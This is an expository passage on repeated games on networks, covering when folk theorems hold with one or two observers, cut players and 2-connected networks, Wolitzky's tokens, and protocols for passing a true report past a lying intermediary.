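The scheme depends on the players speaking simultaneously. If player 2 spoke first and denied that player 1 had shirked, player 4 would do better to agree and keep earning 5 than to contradict player 2 and drop to 4. Player 2 could foresee this and would deny the shirking, because it prefers 5 in every period to one period at 0 followed by 4.5. Like the three-phase strategy, the scheme deters lone deviators but not two observers who collude. If players 2 and 4 are both earning 4 after a conflict, they could jointly accuse an innocent player 1 and earn 4.5 instead.

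### A player with one observer

If player 1 has a single observer, the only possible conflict is between the accused and the accuser. As Laclau notes, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a player deviated and its only neighbour reported it, or the player behaved and the neighbour made the report up. Punishing both, as before, would address this, but it isn't always possible.

Consider three players on a line, with links 1–2 and 2–3, who do not see their payoffs during play. Player 3 is a manager who gives a bonus of 4 to either player 1 or player 2 each period. Players 1 and 2 each choose whether to work. Working costs the worker 1, and the manager gains 2 if player 1 works and 3 if player 2 works. Each player's minmax payoff is 0. If both work and the manager alternates the bonus, the payoffs are 1, 1 and 5. The manager sees whether player 2 works but must rely on player 2's report about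 whether player 1 does.

Take any equilibrium, with payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two workers, and compare two deviations:

- Player 1 never works, but announces what it would have announced had it followed its strategy. Player 2 reports the shirking truthfully. Let $p$ be the discounted share of the bonuses that player 1 receives, so that it earns $4p$.
- Player 1 follows its strategy, but player 2 acts and speaks as if it had seen player 1 shirk in every period. The manager sees and hears exactly what it did before, so player 1's share is again $p$. Player 2 earns at least $4(1-p)-1$.

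Neither deviation can pay more than the equilibrium does, so

$$u_1+u_2\;\ge\;4p+4(1-p)-1\;=\;3.$$

When both work all the time, they earn only 2 between them. No Nash equilibrium therefore gives the payoffs 1, 1 and 5, whatever the discount factor and however elaborate the announcements. Together, the two workers do at most as much work as one person who never shirks. The manager can take the bonus from one suspect only by giving it to the other. It could punish both if it could withhold the bonus altogether.

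When a player has only one observer, the folk theorem therefore fails for some games but still holds for others. In Laclau's model where payoffs depend only on neighbours' actions, the accused player and its only neighbour hold each other to their minmax payoffs, and the neighbour's other neighbours help punish that neighbour. This works on her networks because no third player is a neighbour of both suspects, so nobody has to punish both with a single action. The two-observer condition is needed for the folk theorem to hold for every stage game.

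### One observer without discounting

Ben-Porath and Kahneman also showed that one observer per player is enough if players do not discount future payoffs. Nava specifies that these players judge a stream of payoffs by the *limit inferior* of its running average, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

Under this criterion, the manager could punish both workers after an accusation. It could give every bonus to player 2 for a while, then every bonus to player 1 for ten times as long as the whole past, then every bonus to player 2 for ten times as long as everything before that, and so on. Player 1's share of the bonuses so far would keep swinging between at most 1/11 and at least 10/11. The criterion counts only the low points of each worker's average payoff, which are at most 4/11, so both would do worse than the 1 they earn by cooperating.

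The inequality above fails here because the two workers' low points come at different dates. If the players valued a stream of payoffs by a long-run average that adds up across players, as discounted payoffs do, the two shares would again sum to 1, and one observer would not be enough in this game even without discounting.

### One observer at a time

With discounting, at least two others must be able to observe each player, but they need not both be watching. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, assume that a player can observe anyone's move perfectly at a cost. They contrast this with work by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima, in which players announce noisy signals that they receive for free.

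Observing a player costs money and nobody can see whether an observer has done it, so the observer needs a reason to look rather than guess. Ben-Porath and Kahneman divide time into segments of $K$ periods and assign each player one observer. In each segment, the observer secretly picks a random period in which to look, and the player it watches secretly picks a random period in which to depart from its usual action. At the end of the segment, the two simultaneously announce the periods they picked and what the player did in them. If the observer guessed, or if the player departed from its usual action more often than it should have, their announcements conflict with a probability of at least $1/K$, and even a small chance of severe punishment deters a patient player.

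When the announcements clash, the other players can't tell which of the two is at fault, so they punish both. They can't keep doing this to the same pair, because the actions that hold one of them to its minmax payoff generally don't do so for the other, and eventually another clash would no longer lower the pair's payoffs. This did no harm in the team on the ring, where the two players who sent conflicting reports were bystanders with no shirking of their own to hide. Here one of the two may be hiding a profitable deviation, so every clash must lower their payoffs. The players therefore give the accused a new observer after each clash, so that the next clash involves a different pair, which is why each player needs a second potential observer.

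With only two players, nobody else can take over, so the partners have to watch each other more often after a clash. In the paper's example, each partner earns 1 when both work. The segment length $K$ must satisfy $(C+12)/K<\lambda$, where $C$ is the cost of a look and $\lambda$ is how far each partner's payoff falls short of 1. If a look costs 3, patient partners can each earn 0.9 with segments of just over 150 periods.

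### Telling different people different things

Public announcements spread the news and also ensure that everyone knows what everyone else has heard. With private messages, players may not know what others have heard. Suppose player 1 has worked, and player 4 tells player 3 that player 1 shirked but tells players 1 and 2 that player 1 worked. Player 2 truthfully tells everybody that player 1 worked. Player 3 now has two conflicting reports and expects players 2 and 4 to start doing extra work, while players 1 and 2 have heard nothing unusual and carry on as before. Punishing both senders of conflicting reports doesn't work if the players disagree about whether there is a conflict.

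The same condition on the network applies when players can send private messages to anyone. In 2013 Laclau proved that a folk theorem in perfect Bayesian equilibrium then holds if and only if each player has at least two neighbours. The manager example shows why one neighbour is too few, because it doesn't depend on the messages being public.

Two observers are still enough, though the reason is less obvious. One explanation uses a rule that Laclau applies to players who see only their payoffs, which requires anyone who has deviated to confess afterwards. On the ring, every listener then has three statements about player 1's move, from players 2 and 4 and from player 1 itself. If at most one player lies in a round of messages, at least two of the three statements are true, even if the liar tells different listeners different things. Every listener can therefore learn the truth by believing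 the majority. Player 1 loses nothing by confessing, because it expects both neighbours to report it anyway. With a single neighbour, listeners would have only two statements, and if one were a lie they could not tell which.

A more general remedy is to imitate the public announcement. A protocol from computer science, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, does this when some parties may be faulty. The speaker sends a message to three listeners, who then tell each other what they received. Each listener adopts the majority version, or a fixed default if all three versions differ. If only one player departs from the protocol, the others all adopt the same version, which is the speaker's own if the speaker was honest.

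In a repeated game, different players may lie in successive rounds, and Āzacis and Vida (2025), in *A Byzantine Agreement Protocol for Game Theorists*, show how this can split the group. The speaker sends $a$ to the first listener, $b$ to the second and $c$ to the third, and the default is $b$. The second listener then passes on $a$ instead of $b$. The first and third listeners hold two copies of $a$ and adopt it, while the second listener and the speaker see three different versions and adopt $b$. Āzacis and Vida allow such splits, but they change the majority rule slightly, applying it to each binary digit of the message separately, and construct beliefs consistent with sequential equilibrium under which every player is always sure that all the others have adopted the same version as itself. In the example, the second listener believes that the speaker sent $b$ to everyone and that the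 other two both passed it on wrongly. Because players act on their beliefs, none of them has a reason to behave differently than after a true public announcement.

If one player may lie, private messages can replace a public announcement only when there are at least four players. Similarly, Geffner and Halpern found in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) that players can replace a trusted mediator with messages among themselves if the total number of players is more than three times the number who could deviate together. Laclau's theorem still holds for three players with two neighbours each, because they all see one another and have nothing to report. The smallest network on which players need to communicate is the ring of four.

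Requiring each player to have at least two neighbours is a weak condition. For example, if five players form two triangles that share a corner, everyone has at least two neighbours, so the folk theorem holds with public announcements and with private messages to anyone, even though removing the shared player would cut the network in two. Whether that player is honest matters little as long as the others can reach each other without it.

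## When one player controls the flow of news

Players who can talk only to their neighbours lose the protection that announcements gave them. In the network of two triangles that share a corner, news can pass from one triangle to the other only through the player at that corner, who can withhold, alter or invent it.

### Cut players and 2-connected networks

A *cut player* is a player whose removal disconnects the network, and a network without a cut player is *2-connected*.

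| Network | Cut players | Does everyone have two neighbours? | 2-connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | Players 2 and 3 | No | No |
| Star | The centre | No | No |
| Two triangles sharing a player | The shared player | Yes | No |
| Ring | None | Yes | Yes |

In a 2-connected network of three or more players, everyone has at least two neighbours, since removing a player's only neighbour would isolate that player. The two triangles show that the converse is false, because everyone there has at least two neighbours but the network is not 2-connected. The condition for neighbour-to-neighbour messages is therefore stricter than the one for announcements.

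Benso relies on Hassler Whitney's theorem that a network of at least three players is 2-connected if and only if every two players lie on a common cycle. Two players on a cycle have two routes between them that share no intermediary, so a single lying intermediary can corrupt only one route.

One half of the theorem is immediate, because if two players lie on a cycle and we remove a third, they can still reach each other along the rest of the cycle. For the other half, take a 2-connected network and a player $i$. Any neighbour $j$ of $i$ lies on a cycle with it, because if their link were the only route between them, one of the two would be a cut player. If $j$ is two or more steps from $i$, let $h$ be the player just before $j$ on a shortest route from $i$, and suppose we have already found a cycle through $i$ and $h$. If $j$ is on that cycle, we are done. If not, some route from $j$ to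 $i$ avoids $h$, since $h$ is not a cut player. Let $z$ be the first player on this route who is also on the cycle. We get a cycle through $i$ and $j$ by following the route from $j$ to $z$, going round the old cycle from $z$ to $h$ on the side that contains $i$, and taking the link from $h$ back to $j$. Repeating this step outwards from $i$ covers every player.

With three players, the only 2-connected network is the triangle, in which everyone sees everyone else. Laclau shows that there are three such networks with four players: the ring, the ring with one diagonal added, and the network with every possible link.

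### Why a cut player can defeat the folk theorem

The manager game from the last section shows what goes wrong when one player controls the flow of news. On the line 1–2–3, the manager (player 3) gives a bonus of 4 to one of the two workers in each period and relies on player 2 for news of player 1. Working costs 1, so if both work and share the bonuses equally, each earns 1 per period on average.

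If player 2 reports that player 1 is shirking, the manager must respond the same way whether the report is true or false. The two workers care only about the share $p$ of the bonuses that player 1 gets from then on.

| Player 1's share of the bonuses | Player 1's payoff if it shirks | Player 2's payoff if it lies and keeps working | Who gains by deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Player 2 |
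| 1/4 | 1 | 2 | Player 2 |
| 3/8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Player 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | Player 1 |

To deter player 1 from shirking, the manager must give player 1 at most a quarter of the bonuses. To deter player 2 from lying, the manager must give player 1 at least half. The manager cannot do both, because whatever player 1 loses goes to player 2. In Laclau's application to business partnerships, too, the other members' shares go up when the group cuts the share of a member whom colleagues have reported.

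On the line this happens even with public announcements. Playing the game on the two triangles shows what the cut player adds. Players 1, 2 and 4 form one triangle and players 2, 3 and 5 the other. Players 4 and 5 have no work to do, but the manager can give each of them a present worth 1 in every period without lowering its own payoff. With public announcements, patient workers could now each get a payoff of 1, since player 4 would publicly contradict a false accusation against player 1.

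If players can talk only to their neighbours, player 4's messages can reach the manager only through player 2. Suppose first that player 1 always shirks but sends the messages it would send if it were working, while players 2 and 4 see the shirking and follow their strategies. Now suppose instead that player 1 works and player 2 simulates the first case. Player 2 works out what a shirking player 1 and an honest player 4 would have told it, making any random draws on their behalf, and behaves towards players 3 and 5 as if it had received those messages. Players 3 and 5 can't tell the two cases apart, so the share $p$ is the same in both and the table applies again. Players 1 and 4 may notice the lie, but they can tell only each other and player 2.

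The same argument works on any network with a cut player. Player 1 is on one side of the cut player and the manager is on another. The cut player takes the role of player 2, and everyone else receives presents.

### Moves as messages

Renault and Tomala (1998) proved in *Repeated proximity games* that the condition is also sufficient if players do not discount the future. In that case, a folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the network is 2-connected. Nava explains that the players in their model have no separate channel for messages, so they signal through their moves, which does not lower their long-run payoffs.

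For example, four players on a ring could follow a fixed timetable. They play the agreed moves for 10 periods and signal for 5, then play for 20 and signal for 5, then play for 30, and so on. While signalling, they use two of their actions as a code. Each player spends the first two periods showing which of its neighbours, if either, it has seen deviate, and the next three showing who, if anyone, it now believes deviated.

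If player 1 has deviated, players 2 and 4 both signal this to player 3. If player 2 makes the accusation up, player 4 doesn't signal anything about player 1, and player 3 knows that player 2 is lying. A Nash equilibrium only has to deter deviations by a single player, so if player 1 had deviated, player 4 would be honest and would have signalled too. Players 1 and 3 then signal player 2's name to player 4, and the three hold player 2 to its minmax payoff from then on. Signalling takes up 500 of the 51,000 periods in the first hundred rounds. A deviator can escape punishment for one or two stretches of play, but these make up a shrinking share of the game.

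This argument relies on the liar being the same player throughout. Protocols that work when a different player may lie in each round are harder to build. Renault and Tomala's result is also easier to prove because it is for Nash equilibrium. The working-paper version, *Repeated Proximity Games* (Renault and Tomala, 1997), extended it to sequential equilibrium and to finitely repeated games.

Their result is compatible with Ben-Porath and Kahneman's finding that one observer is enough without discounting, because that finding relied on players who judge their payoffs only by the low points of a running average. *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) sets out a more common standard, *uniform equilibrium*, which requires that in every sufficiently long finite version of the game, no player can gain more than a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The manager's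 ever longer swings between the two workers fail this test. After a long stretch in its favour, a worker has had more than 3.6 per period in bonuses, so deviating is profitable if the game ends about then. No other division of the bonuses passes the test either, because the argument from the table applies at every date.

A network can also let punishers coordinate in secret, which the convention about minmax payoffs rules out. On the ring of four, player 1 cannot see player 3, but players 2 and 4 can. If player 3 randomises its move in one period, players 2 and 4 can use that move as a shared coin toss in the next. In a three-player example in the 2011 survey, two punishers can hold the third player's payoff to 0 if they randomise independently and to −1/2 if they coordinate their draws. In such a game, some payoffs below the usual minmax may also be equilibrium payoffs.

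### Players who do not know the network

On the ring, player 3 could tell that player 2 was lying because it knew that player 4 also observes player 1. If player 3 knew only its own neighbours, it could not be sure what player 4's silence meant, because player 4 might not be a neighbour of player 1.

In *Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems*, Tomala (2011) studied players who know only who their own neighbours are and, according to Nava, the total number of players. Knowing the total should make it harder for a liar to invent people. A *fault reporting* protocol starts whenever somebody makes a faulty move and ends by publicly revealing who made it. Tomala showed that such a protocol exists if and only if the network is 2-connected, the same condition as before, so patient players do not need to know the whole network.

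The condition becomes weaker if players share *authentication keys*, random numbers that they attach to their messages and only the intended recipients know. Fault reporting is then possible if and only if the network stays connected when any single *link* is removed. The two triangles meet this condition because there is a way round every link.

Suppose that players 1 and 4 share secret keys with player 3, and that everybody sends messages at fixed times. Player 2 cannot forge their messages but can discard them. If nothing arrives from either player 1 or player 4, player 3 knows that player 2 is to blame, because only one player deviates. If only player 4's messages are missing, player 1 can confirm that player 4 sent them. This does not work on a line, because if player 1's messages go missing, either player 1 may have failed to send them or player 2 may have failed to pass them on, and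 nobody else can observe the link between them.

### Games that cooperate despite a cut player

These theorems are about whether the folk theorem holds on a network for every payoff function. If the network has a cut player, the folk theorem fails for some game, but players may still cooperate in other games on the same network, as the team of four did on the line and the players in the prisoner's dilemma did on the star.

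Even the manager game needs only a small change, which is to let the manager keep a bonus instead of paying it out. When player 2 reports that player 1 has shirked, the manager keeps the bonuses that player 1 would have received and goes on paying player 2 in every other period. Player 1 then gets 0 instead of 1, so player 1 will work if it is patient enough. Player 2 gets 1 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. Keeping or paying the bonus does not affect the manager's payoff, so the manager is willing to follow the rule. The cut player still controls the news about player 1 but no longer profits from changing it.

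### Matching what public information would allow

A cut player may also be the one who cheats. In Wolitzky's model, each player chooses a separate action for each neighbour, and neighbours can exchange any number of rounds of private messages between periods, so news can cross the whole network before anyone acts again. Wolitzky says that a means of communication *replicates public information* if, at the given discount factor, it lets players reach every equilibrium payoff list they could reach if everyone saw every action. Unlike a folk theorem, this definition applies however patient the players are, and it requires only the payoffs that public information would make possible.

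The difference shows up on the line 1–2–3 with a prisoner's dilemma on each link. The payoffs are as before, with $l=1$, except that player 2's extra gain from defecting on a cooperating neighbour is 1.4 with player 1 and 0.4 with player 3, and the outer players' extra gain is 0.4. With $\delta=\tfrac12$, and with punishment by defecting forever, player 2's average payoffs are:

| What player 2 does | If everyone sees it | If each neighbour sees only its own link |
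|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with both | 2 | 2 |
| Cheats player 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Cheats both at once | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If all moves are public, player 3 can punish player 2 for cheating player 1, and player 2 stays honest. If moves are not public, player 1 can complain only to player 2. Player 2 can then cheat player 1 but act and talk towards player 3 as an honest player would, so player 3 cannot detect the cheating. Player 2 gains 0.2 by doing this, so talk cannot sustain full cooperation.

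This matters only at intermediate discount factors. Below about 0.47, player 2 would cheat both neighbours even if everyone saw it. From about 0.58 upwards, player 1 can deter player 2 without help, so communication is unnecessary.

Wolitzky proved that cheap talk replicates public information for every game if the network is 2-connected, and that otherwise it fails for some game. On a 2-connected network, players tell their neighbours what happened on their own links and pass on what they hear, until everyone has heard about every link. If somebody lies about a link, the neighbour who hears the lie eventually gets a conflicting report by a route that avoids the liar. That neighbour then sends an alert, which spreads round the liar in the same way, and from the next period everybody plays the mutual-minmax equilibrium that Wolitzky assumes every link has.

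This punishment falls on everybody, so nobody has to find out who lied. Each player also has an interest in carrying it out, because the others will do so whatever that player does.

### Tokens

On other networks, Wolitzky's solution is to give players *tokens*, which have no value in themselves, look alike, can be divided without limit and can be handed to neighbours. A player in the middle can say any number in a message, but it can't hand over more tokens than it has. It can still pass on too few.

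In the prisoner's dilemma on the line, a simple rule can sustain cooperation. Player 1 gives player 2 a token whenever player 2 cooperates with player 1, and player 3 cooperates with player 2 only after receiving a token from player 2. If player 2 cheats player 1, it has no token to give player 3, so player 3 doesn't cooperate with it. Wolitzky compares the token to a dollar bill that buys cooperation. The idea comes from the economics of money, in which a token can replace a public record of who has behaved well.

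Tokens can replicate public information on every connected network in Wolitzky's model. The general construction is more elaborate because news must travel in all directions and there may be many possible outcomes to report. Wolitzky picks a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects everyone without forming a cycle. The players at the ends of the tree, called leaves, start with all the tokens, and the players in between start with none. He also numbers every possible outcome of a period's play.

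On the line, each link has four possible outcomes, so there are 16 in all. Let "everyone cooperates" be number 1. Players 1 and 3 start with 128 tokens each. If everyone cooperates in period 0, the rest of the period goes as follows:

1. The players tell their neighbours what happened. Player 2 tells player 1 about its play with player 3, and player 3 about its play with player 1.
2. Player 1 sends 1 token to player 3 through player 2.
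3. Player 3 checks that this matches the outcome it believes in, adds 1 token of its own and sends 2 back through player 2.
4. Player 1 checks that it has received 2 tokens. It then sends player 3 a large transfer of 64 tokens through player 2, and player 3 returns it the same way.

If player 2 cheats player 1, player 1 stops sending it tokens. Player 2 then has none to give player 3, who is still expecting one. Player 3 learns that something is wrong and defects on player 2 from the next period on. Player 2 now gets 1.7 instead of 2.2, so it no longer wants to cheat.

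The return trip is meant to detect subtler lies. When the agreed play involves chance, several outcomes may be legitimate, and player 2 could tell each neighbour a different one. Suppose player 1 believes the outcome was number 5 and player 3 believes it was number 3. Player 1 sends 5 tokens and expects 10 back. Player 2 passes on 3 and keeps 2, and player 3 adds 3 and returns 6. Player 2 then has 8 tokens, 2 short of the 10 it needs. If the beliefs are the other way round, player 1 sends 3 tokens, player 3 expects 5, and player 2 cannot make up the difference. Either way, player 1 does not get the number it expects and withholds the large transfer, so player 3 learns that something is wrong.

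The small transfers halve each period, so the leaves never run out. The large transfer grows each period, from 64 to 96, 112, 120 and so on towards 128. This growth stops player 2 from keeping one large transfer and using it to fake the next. If it kept the 64 tokens from period 0, it could collect at most 8 more during the next period's checks, well short of 96.

Tokens don't solve the manager's problem. Suppose player 1 shirks but hands over tokens as an honest worker would, and player 2 reports the shirking. The manager sees the same thing as when player 1 works and player 2 treats player 1 as a shirker, so it still cannot tell which of them is at fault. Wolitzky's players don't need to know, because they punish both partners on a link. Tokens are also less powerful than private letters, because players 1 and 3 on the line cannot use them to coordinate their moves without player 2 noticing.

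### What tokens need in order to work

Three of Wolitzky's examples show that tokens can fail if players don't know certain things, or if tokens are indivisible. All three use the same game, played on the line. In each period player 2 can do player 1 a favour, which raises player 1's payoff by 1 and lowers player 2's by 1. Players 2 and 3 earn 3 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. If all moves are public and $\delta$ is at least 1/2, player 2 does the favour in every period, because player 3 would otherwise switch to Y. The payoffs are then 1, 2 and 3.

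Now suppose player 2 starts with either no tokens or as many as player 1 has, and only player 2 knows which. If it has tokens, it can use them in place of those player 1 would have given it. It can then stop giving favours without player 3 noticing, and earn 3 instead of 2. Wolitzky's theorem requires the players to know everyone's starting amounts, but the amounts matter little as long as every leaf has some tokens.

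Indivisible tokens fail because their number is finite. Once player 3 holds as many as it ever will, player 2 never has to give it any more on balance. Player 2 therefore doesn't need player 1's tokens and can stop the favours. Halving the transfers avoids this, and so would giving the leaves new tokens in every period.

In the last example, two coin tosses decide whether players 1 and 2 are linked and whether players 2 and 3 are. Only the two players concerned learn each result. When both links exist, player 2 can pretend to player 3 that it has no link with player 1, and refuse the favours. This raises its expected payoff from 1.25 to 1.5. Player 1's tokens could prove that the link exists, but player 2 can withhold them from player 3. Tokens are therefore not always better than public announcements, which would solve the problem by letting player 1 tell player 3 about the link directly.

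### When tokens enlarge the set of equilibria

Tokens never rule out an equilibrium, because players can always ignore them. They make new payoffs possible whenever public information would allow a combination of payoffs that players cannot reach without tokens. This condition is hard to check directly, because nobody knows how to compute all the equilibrium payoffs of a general game with private monitoring at a fixed discount factor.

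Wolitzky gives a condition that is easier to check. It applies to a *subtree*, a part of the network in which any two players are connected by only one route through the whole network. On each link of the subtree, the signal must consist of independent signals about each partner's action. The condition compares the payoffs possible on the subtree when everyone sees everything with those possible when partners base their play on each link only on what has happened on that link. If the first set includes a payoff list that no mixture of the link-by-link equilibria gives, tokens enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs on the whole network. A similar comparison that allows partners to talk on each link shows when tokens do better than cheap talk.

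In many games, including some in which neighbours trade favours over time, any subtree of three or more players is enough. The line and the star have such subtrees, and so does any network in which a chain of two links is attached to a larger group. The two triangles have a cut player but no subtree, because each player in a triangle can reach either of the others directly or through the third. For that network, one has to compare what public information and cheap talk allow in the particular game.

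## Getting a true report past players who may lie

On a 2-connected network, a report can always reach its receiver by a path that avoids a single liar, but the receiver may get two conflicting reports and must work out which is true. This is harder than in Renault and Tomala's Nash equilibrium, because sequentially rational strategies must also work when the liar changes from one player to another.

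The difficulty is easier to see without the repeated game. A sender S knows something, for example that player 1 has cheated. A receiver R needs to know it but is not S's neighbour, so the message has to go through other players, who may pass on a different one. The players talk in rounds, and everyone speaks simultaneously within a round.

### The same liar throughout

Computer scientists study this problem for networks of machines, some of which an adversary controls. In the standard model, the adversary chooses at most $t$ machines before the start and controls the same ones throughout. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork and colleagues, 1993) assumes that machines send each neighbour a private message. R can then be certain of learning S's message if and only if at least $2t+1$ paths join S and R and have no other machines in common. With one liar, this takes three paths.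 S sends the message along all three, at most one copy is wrong, and R believes the majority.

With only two paths, a go-between on one of them can act exactly as it would if S had sent a different message, and R can't tell which path is honest. Accepting a small risk of error does not help. *Secure Communication in Minimal Connectivity Models* (Franklin and Wright, 2000) shows that when S has two equally likely messages, an adversary can make R wrong at least a quarter of the time under any protocol.

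Two paths are enough, they found, if a go-between cannot tell its two neighbours different things and R accepts a tiny risk of error. Renault and Tomala (2007), in *Probabilistic reliability and privacy of communication using multicast in general neighbor networks*, describe the simplest case, a ring of four in which S and R sit opposite each other with go-betweens A and B on either side. Suppose A reports that S said "no" and B reports that S said "yes". Either S said "yes" and A is lying, or S said "no" and B is lying. Three more rounds settle it:

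1. A picks a random number and sends it to its neighbours, S and R. B does not hear it.
2. If the message is "yes", S repeats A's number to A and B. If it is "no", S sends a fixed number, say 0.
3. B passes on to R the number it has heard from S.

R concludes "yes" if it gets A's number back. If A is the liar, A can only choose which number to send, and S and B return it faithfully. If B is the liar and S has said "no", B has never heard the number and must guess it. With a million possible numbers, its chance of guessing right is one in a million. The players run the same test with A and B swapped, in case the reports conflict the other way round.

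Franklin and Wright's protocol handles longer paths with a kind of checksum. Every go-between draws two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and sends them along its path to both S and R. S then attaches $aM+b$ to its message $M$ for each such pair. A liar who changes $M$ must also change the checksum to match, which requires knowing $a$. Suppose the players calculate modulo 101 and the liar sees the message 5 with the checksum 55. The true pair may be $a=7$ and $b=20$, but every other value of $a$ fits equally well with some $b$, so the liar has to guess and the forgery works one time in 101. R believes the version whose checksums are correct for the largest number of paths.

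These random numbers are authentication keys like those in Tomala's protocol, except that the players create them while they talk instead of sharing them beforehand.

### A different liar in every round

Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust Communication on Networks*, allow at most one player to lie in each round, but the liar can change between rounds. This breaks the three-round test on the ring. Suppose S has said "yes", A falsely reports "no", and the test begins. S correctly repeats A's number, but B passes on a different one, so R doesn't get A's number back and wrongly concludes "no". The model allows this because A and B lie in different rounds.

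Trusting the majority of reports from three paths also fails. Suppose S can send a message to R along three paths, through A1 then A2, B1 then B2, or C1 then C2.

| Who really cheated | Lie in the first relay | Lie in the second relay | What R hears from A2, B2, C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | A1 says "player 2" | B2 says "player 3" | 2, 3, 1 |
| Player 2 | C1 says "player 1" | B2 says "player 3" | 2, 3, 1 |

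R hears the same thing in both cases, so whatever it concludes will be wrong in one of them.

With five paths, the vote would succeed because at most two copies would be wrong. But if each path has $k$ go-betweens, up to $k$ copies may be wrong, so a single vote needs $2k+1$ paths. Sending the message repeatedly keeps the number of paths needed from growing with $k$. According to *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017), $m$ liars per round can spoil at most $2m(T-1)$ copies in $T$ rounds, since a faulty node can corrupt both the copy it sends and the copy it stores. Its protocols require more than $4m$ disjoint paths between any two nodes that are not neighbours, so a single liar requires at least five.

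Other protocols need fewer paths. Several computer science papers had already studied an adversary who moves between nodes, although Laclau and colleagues thought none had. *On Proactive Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* showed that $2t+1$ paths are still enough when the adversary may corrupt a different set of $t$ nodes in each round, and Patra, Choudhary and colleagues (2008) built on that result in *Efficient Perfectly Reliable and Secure Communication Tolerating Mobile Adversary*. Rangan, Srinathan and Raghavendra (2009), in *Perfectly reliable and secure message transmission tolerating mobile adversary*, likewise found that the adversary's movement doesn't change what is possible. So three private paths are enough when one player lies in each round and the liar may change, although R can't simply count votes. Laclau and colleagues added a protocol that needs only two paths.

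### Six rounds on the ring of four

They prove that R can learn S's message with probability one, even if the liar changes over time, if and only if S and R are neighbours or two disjoint paths join them. This condition is necessary because otherwise some player is on every path from S to R and could deceive R, as player 2 could deceive the manager. The published version, *Communication on networks and strong reliability* (2024), has the same condition.

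To show that two paths suffice, Laclau and colleagues let players send subset messages, as Benso does. On the ring of four, the protocol takes six rounds. In round 1, S tells A and B the message jointly. From round 2 to round 6:

- A and B each send the message to S and R jointly, together with a fresh key, a random number between 0 and 1.
- If S hears a go-between send the wrong message, in the next round it accuses that go-between to A and B jointly. The accusation names the round and quotes the key that the go-between sent in it.
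- A go-between who has received an accusation from S repeats it in every later round.

R only listens. If the two go-betweens, A and B, send the same message in the same round, that message must be right, since at most one of them is lying. Otherwise R waits until one go-between has sent the same message three times. R then accepts the message unless the other go-between has quoted the key from the first copy by the time the third arrives.

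A and B aren't neighbours, so B can learn A's key only from S. So when B quotes the right key, R can conclude that S really complained about A.

In the following run, S's message is "yes" and the two go-betweens take turns lying:

| Round | A sends | B sends | S's accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **no**, 0.31 | yes, 0.84 | none |
| 3 | **no**, 0.77 | yes, 0.12 | A in round 2, key 0.31 |
| 4 | yes, 0.05 | **no**, 0.66 | A in round 3, key 0.77 |
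| 5 | **no**, 0.48 | yes, 0.93 | B in round 4, key 0.66 |
| 6 | yes, 0.20 | **no**, 0.59 | A in round 5, key 0.48 |

A and B never agree, so R has to look for three copies. A has sent "no" in rounds 2, 3 and 5. B should have repeated S's first accusation in round 4, but B was lying then and left the accusation out. In round 5 A is the liar, so B follows the protocol and tells R that A lied in round 2 with the key 0.31. R heard that key from A itself, so it rejects A's "no". B has sent "yes" in rounds 2, 3 and 5. A never heard the key 0.84, so it has not quoted it, and R accepts "yes".

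Now suppose that S's message is again "yes" but B lies in every round. B keeps sending "no" and claims that S has accused A of lying in round 2, giving 0.58 as A's key for that round. The key was 0.31, so R ignores the accusation and accepts "yes" after A's third copy in round 4. By then A has also passed on S's accusation against B, with the correct key 0.84, so R doesn't accept B's three copies of "no". B could guess A's key any finite number of times and would still have probability zero of getting it right, because keys are drawn from a continuous range. With six-digit keys, each guess would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

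R always gets an answer because there are five rounds of reporting. If A and B disagree in all five, then in each round one of them tells the truth, so either A or B does so at least three times. R never accepts a false message because, if a go-between lies in three rounds, everyone else is honest in those rounds. S accuses the liar by the second of these rounds, and the other go-between passes the accusation on by the third.

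### Longer paths

When the paths have more go-betweens, R is no longer next to the players who heard S, and the message has to advance one player at a time. Two disjoint paths make a ring of $n$ players, including S and R. After round 1, the protocol runs in blocks of $2n-3$ rounds. In each round, the players who know the message send it to both their neighbours on the ring, the others send a blank, and everybody adds a fresh key. If a player hears the next player towards R send a false message, or any message before that neighbour could have learnt one, the player sends an accusation that quotes the key. The accusation travels backwards round the ring until it reaches the player on the far side of the accused.

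At the end of a block, a player who does not yet know the message accepts one from the neighbour on its S side if the neighbour sent it $n-1$ times in that block and no accusation with the right key had arrived about the first copy by the time of the last. If the neighbour was lying in all $n-1$ of those rounds, everyone else was honest in them. The accusation then has just enough time to pass through the $n-2$ other players in the $n-2$ rounds after the first copy.

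Each block also informs at least one new player. Suppose the last informed player on one side of the ring lies in $x$ rounds of the block. It sends the true message in the other $2n-3-x$ rounds, and its uninformed neighbour can start counting $n-1$ copies from any of the first $n-1-x$ of those rounds. To stop the neighbour from learning, the player behind the informed one has to discredit each of these starting points with a false accusation, and it can make only one per round. Blocking one side therefore takes at least $x+(n-1-x)=n-1$ rounds of misbehaviour, and blocking both takes at least $2n-2$. The block has only $2n-3$ rounds, and only one player can misbehave in each round.

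After round 1, $n-3$ players don't know the message yet, so R learns it after at most

$$1+(2n-3)(n-3)$$

rounds. That is 6 for the ring of four, 28 for six players and 120 for ten. With six, S tells A1 and B1 in round 1. By round 10, A2 or B2 knows the message. If it is A2, then by round 19 either R or B2 has learnt it too, and by round 28 R knows it for certain.

The only facts about the network that the players need are who their own neighbours on the ring are and the number $n$, but they talk a great deal. Laclau and colleagues apply their theorem to firms in which employees report to several managers, and count more than a hundred meetings to get one message through the six-player ring.

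### A sender who misbehaves after the first round

No protocol can stop S from starting with a false message, and R will learn whatever S tells A and B together in round 1. S can later withhold accusations or make false ones. Laclau and colleagues explain in slides from 2022 that this later misbehaviour is harmless on the ring of four. In a round when S misbehaves, A and B are both honest, so they send the same message and R accepts it.

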